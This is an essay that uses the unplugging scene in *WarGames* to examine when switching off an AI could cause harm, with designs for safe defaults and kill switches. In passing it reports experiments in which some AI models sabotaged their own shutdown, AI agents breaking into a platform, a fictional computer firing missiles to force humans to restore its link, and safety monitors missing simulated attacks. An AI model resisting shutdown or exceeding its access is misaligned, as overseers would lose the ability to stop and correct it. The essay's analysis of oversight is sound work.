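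The film's silos would need only a timer and a stored order, not AI, to launch after losing contact, so a policy about AI might not apply to them. They would break the older Air Force rule that nobody may launch without an authenticated order.

AI is more likely to enter the system through the warnings. The US is modernising its nuclear command network, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. These systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track launches. A president could keep full control of the launch decision and still be badly misled by such a system. Beringer keeps control during both false alarms, but the WOPR supplies the pictures on his screens. He learns that the second attack is false by telephoning the bases, which he can do without the WOPR.

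## How the scene is used in arguments about switching off AI

People writing about AI often mention *WarGames* but seldom the unplugging scene. The clearest exception is Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity post. Fortnow rewatched the film in November 2023, while OpenAI was in turmoil over firing its chief executive, Sam Altman. He thought the dangers of AI might have been behind the firing, and he counted *WarGames* among the films that had played up those dangers. He ends the post by quoting McKittrick's reply and joking that he would have unplugged the silos, without applying the reply to OpenAI or any other real company.

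### What other writers take from the film

"There is no single WOPR left to unplug," writes Tom Crick, who covers technology and public policy, in *Which games not to play* (2026). He is writing about computer security, although the line sounds like an argument about off switches. The film puts the danger in one machine in one room, whereas today's weak points are spread across cloud services, software suppliers and networks. Crick is more interested in the opening scene, where an officer hesitates to launch and the military treats the hesitation as a defect. He thinks the military should have asked whether the hesitation contained useful judgement, and what it should never have handed to a machine.

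In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, uses the film's title to name the problem of software that pursues a fixed goal without limits on how it may do so. He was writing after a series of break-ins by AI agents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Desai says that only humans "go rogue", and objects that using the phrase for AI agents makes the companies look helpless when they could have set limits. His complaint about blame is fair, but a company that failed to set limits may still find its agents hard to stop.

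Garrett Gross, a security specialist interviewed by IT Brew, would have people write the rules in advance and machines enforce them, starting with a rule that the WOPR may not look for launch codes. Resilience's *Could AI lead to the destruction of civilization?* (2026) compares the WOPR's false attack to the unexpected behaviour of modern AI. The critic Ryan Britt, quoted in Slashdot's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Anticipated Our Current AI Fears 40 Years Ago* (2023), finds the computer frightening because it cannot tell a game from real life. collapse2050 makes much the same point in *The Deadly Consequences of Trusting AI*.

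Others use the film to discuss nuclear weapons. *Let's Play Global Thermonuclear War, AI Style* argues against letting AI control them at all. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that in stories like *WarGames* the computer either can launch the missiles itself or convinces humans to launch them by simulating an attack. The WOPR first simulates an attack, then tries to launch the missiles itself.

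Articles about unplugging AI tend not to mention *WarGames*. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) warns that "there's no single plug to pull", which is close to Crick's wording, but it does not refer to the film.

### Four ways that switching off an AI could go wrong

Shutting down an AI might trigger a harmful action somewhere else or cut off a service people depend on. The AI might also resist, persuade its operators to leave it on, or have copies running elsewhere. People often treat these as one problem, although they call for different remedies.

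McKittrick's warning is a good example of shutdown causing harm elsewhere. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay prompted by that question from officials at the British Foreign Office, comes closest to this case under "defence". The term covers weapons and other means of retaliating against anyone who tries to disable a system, including means held in reserve as a deterrent. The silos fit that description, although their designers presumably meant to deter the Soviets, not US officers trying to disconnect the computer.

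When people depend on a service, the harm comes from losing it. The essay's examples include large banks, telecoms and energy production. People who benefit from such a system also have a reason to oppose shutting it down, so it is hard to say who the "we" in the essay's title is. The scene is only loosely relevant here. NORAD has removed the crews who used to turn the keys, so it relies on the WOPR to launch in a real war. But nobody in the room would miss the WOPR's services that night or argue for keeping it on to preserve them.

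The WOPR makes no attempt to stay on, so the scene offers no evidence about AI that resists shutdown. The evidence for such resistance comes from experiments in which some AI models have sometimes sabotaged their own shutdown, as Komando (2026) reports in *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan*.

The scene is also no guide to stopping an AI that has copied itself, because Beringer and McKittrick both assume that the WOPR is one machine and that pulling its plug would stop it. An AI that had spread across the world's computers would be much harder to stop. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a shutdown of the whole internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one. The first two would also cut off many people who depend on electronics or the internet,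 so attacking the copies could cause the same losses that make people reluctant to switch an AI off.

### Colossus, which does fight back

Fortnow mentions *WarGames* alongside *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons. The president explains that this will take emotion and flawed thinking out of the decision (Roysdon, 2026, *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI*). McKittrick makes much the same case against the launch crews in *WarGames*. Colossus then discovers that the Soviets have a similar computer, Guardian, and the two governments allow the machines to link up.

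According to a plot summary quoted in an online discussion, *AI Escaping Human Control*, the leaders of both countries then cut the link between the computers because they worry that the machines are trading secrets. The computers demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at an oil field in Siberia, Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas, and the humans hurriedly restore the connection.

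In both films, cutting a connection leads to a missile launch, or would, but for different reasons. Colossus notices that the humans have cut its link to another computer, objects, and attacks to make them restore it. That is very close to shutdown resistance, although the humans left the power on. The WOPR makes no demands, and a launch from the silos would not be an attempt to change anyone's mind.

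The leaders in *Colossus* can stop the attacks by giving in. In *WarGames*, Beringer has nobody to give in to, and leaving the WOPR on looks no safer, because it is searching for the launch code. But engineers could have removed the danger in *WarGames* beforehand by changing what the silos do when they lose contact. With Colossus, they would have had to take away its weapons or give it different aims.

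Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?* uses *Colossus* to argue that a modern AI would not need missiles, because it would already be running systems that people depend on too much to turn off. That may well be a bigger worry than nuclear blackmail, but *Colossus* is an odd film to support it, since the computers make the leaders restore the link by firing missiles at them.

### McKittrick's argument on a power grid and in a hospital

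McKittrick's case against unplugging has three premises:

1. Something dangerous depends on a signal from the computer.
2. It will act harmfully if the signal stops.
3. Nobody can disconnect it, or replace the signal, in time.

If all three premises are true, switching off the computer will cause harm. The same argument could apply to an AI today, but the first premise is false for most uses of AI. For example, if a company turns off an AI that drafts its letters, someone has to write them.

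An AI that told each power station on a grid how much electricity to produce would be a better candidate. The first premise would be true, since a badly run grid can black out a city. The second depends on what the stations do when the instructions stop. If they follow their last instructions, as McKittrick says the silos would, they keep producing the same amount of power. That may be fine for a while, because stations can automatically correct small mismatches between supply and demand. But demand changes during the day, and the mismatch could eventually become large enough to cause blackouts.

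The delay makes the third premise doubtful. Engineers could telephone the stations and run the grid by hand if the company still employed enough people who knew how. If it had let them go, as NORAD did with its launch crews, the premise might well be true.

A hospital is a harder case. Suppose an AI adjusts the pumps that drip drugs into patients' veins. If the AI stops sending instructions, a pump delivering a strong painkiller should probably stop, because too much can stop a patient's breathing. A pump delivering a drug that keeps up blood pressure should probably continue, because stopping it suddenly can kill the patient. The hospital would therefore have to choose a rule for each drug and sound an alarm so that a nurse could take over.

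Whether the nurses could take over in time depends on how many pumps there are. If the AI controls 300 pumps and ten nurses are free, each nurse has 30 pumps to check. At two minutes per pump, the last patient waits an hour. This can happen even if every pump is easy to operate by hand. NORAD has the same problem with disarming over a thousand missiles.

In both examples, shutting down the AI is much easier when there is no emergency. A hospital that plans to turn off its AI next Tuesday can bring in more nurses, whereas Beringer has about six minutes. The hospital can also test the second premise beforehand by switching off the AI on one ward on a quiet afternoon, with staff standing by. Netflix does something similar, according to IT Brew, when it simulates regional outages to see how its systems respond. Nobody could safely test the film's silos that way, except perhaps with the warheads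 removed and the engines disabled.

Even when all the argument's premises are true, switching the AI off may still be the better choice, for example if it is giving hundreds of patients the wrong doses and the shutdown would cause an hour of confusion.

### Safe defaults, and why designers might skip them

The obvious reply to McKittrick is that NORAD should never have built silos that would launch if the WOPR were shut down. Designers can choose what equipment does when it loses contact with an AI, and they can keep people ready to take over. GeekWire compares this approach to household wiring, where builders put a breaker on each circuit rather than try to make the electricity itself safe. The breaker trips regardless of what caused the surge. Similarly, software outside the AI could limit what the AI can access.

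That advice is sensible, and it would have kept the WOPR away from the launch codes. But a breaker protects a house by cutting the power, which assumes that the house is safe without it. McKittrick's objection is that turning something off can itself be dangerous. Cutting the power would endanger someone who depends on an electric ventilator at home, unless the ventilator has a battery.

The same difficulty affects a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. As Axios describes it, advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would stop any AI running on them. The licence works rather like the train driver's pedal, since the chips stop without it. This would be a useful way to stop a dangerous AI. If the same chips also ran the hospital's pumps, however, a fault in the licensing system could leave the nurses with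 300 alarms, so the chips can fail safe only if the equipment that relies on them does too.

Designers may also know how to do all this and still not do it. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that developers who compete for customers have good reasons to make their systems fast, resistant to breakdowns and hard to do without. Human takeover is expensive because the hospital has to pay nurses to practise for a failure that may never happen. A company that skips the expense can charge less, and its customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong.

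*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national strategy for AI. If so, competition could encourage safe design. This is more plausible for countries than for companies, because a country suffers from its own blackouts, while a company can leave much of the harm to other people.

The Resilience article offers another reason for hope. Its author, Kurt Cobb, thinks that even if people were foolish enough to try letting AI run critical infrastructure unsupervised, disasters along the way would slow and then stop them. That could work for systems that fail often and in small ways. Food distribution, Cobb's own example, may give less warning, because most American communities have only about three days' supply in shops and restaurants, and shop workers would not know how to repair an AI ordering system. A rule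 like the silos' gives no warning, because it does nothing until the signal stops. NORAD could have gone for years without an accident and concluded that the rule was safe.

### The case that someone can always cut the power

Many people find all this too complicated, since computers need electricity and people control it. President Trump, quoted by Axios, said that humans will "always have something to stop them", and imagined using "a little gear" on a robot he didn't like. In *AI Escaping Human Control*, one user points out that Colossus is protected by its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Another replies that humans built the fortress and turned on the moat, and that until AI can do such things for itself, "we always have access to the shut-off switch".

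There are good reasons to think people could switch off a dangerous AI. The largest AI models need many specialised chips in buildings that people own and maintain, so such a model could not easily evade a shutdown by running on someone's laptop. Companies are also building better ways to stop their systems. OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one agent or a customer's entire account and block the credentials an agent needs to continue. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that an off button could be invaluable against a less capable AI, even if a superintelligent one could prevent people from pressing it.

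People first have to notice that there is something to switch off. When Anthropic tested its monitoring system with 40 simulated attacks, the system missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. Once people notice a problem, they have to find every machine that matters, agree to turn them off and do it quickly enough. Each of those steps could be slow if the AI is spread over several companies and countries.

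The argument also does not cover what happens after the power goes off. Beringer has people ready to pull the plug. McKittrick could agree with everything in the argument about electricity and shut-off switches, and he would still tell the general to leave the WOPR on.
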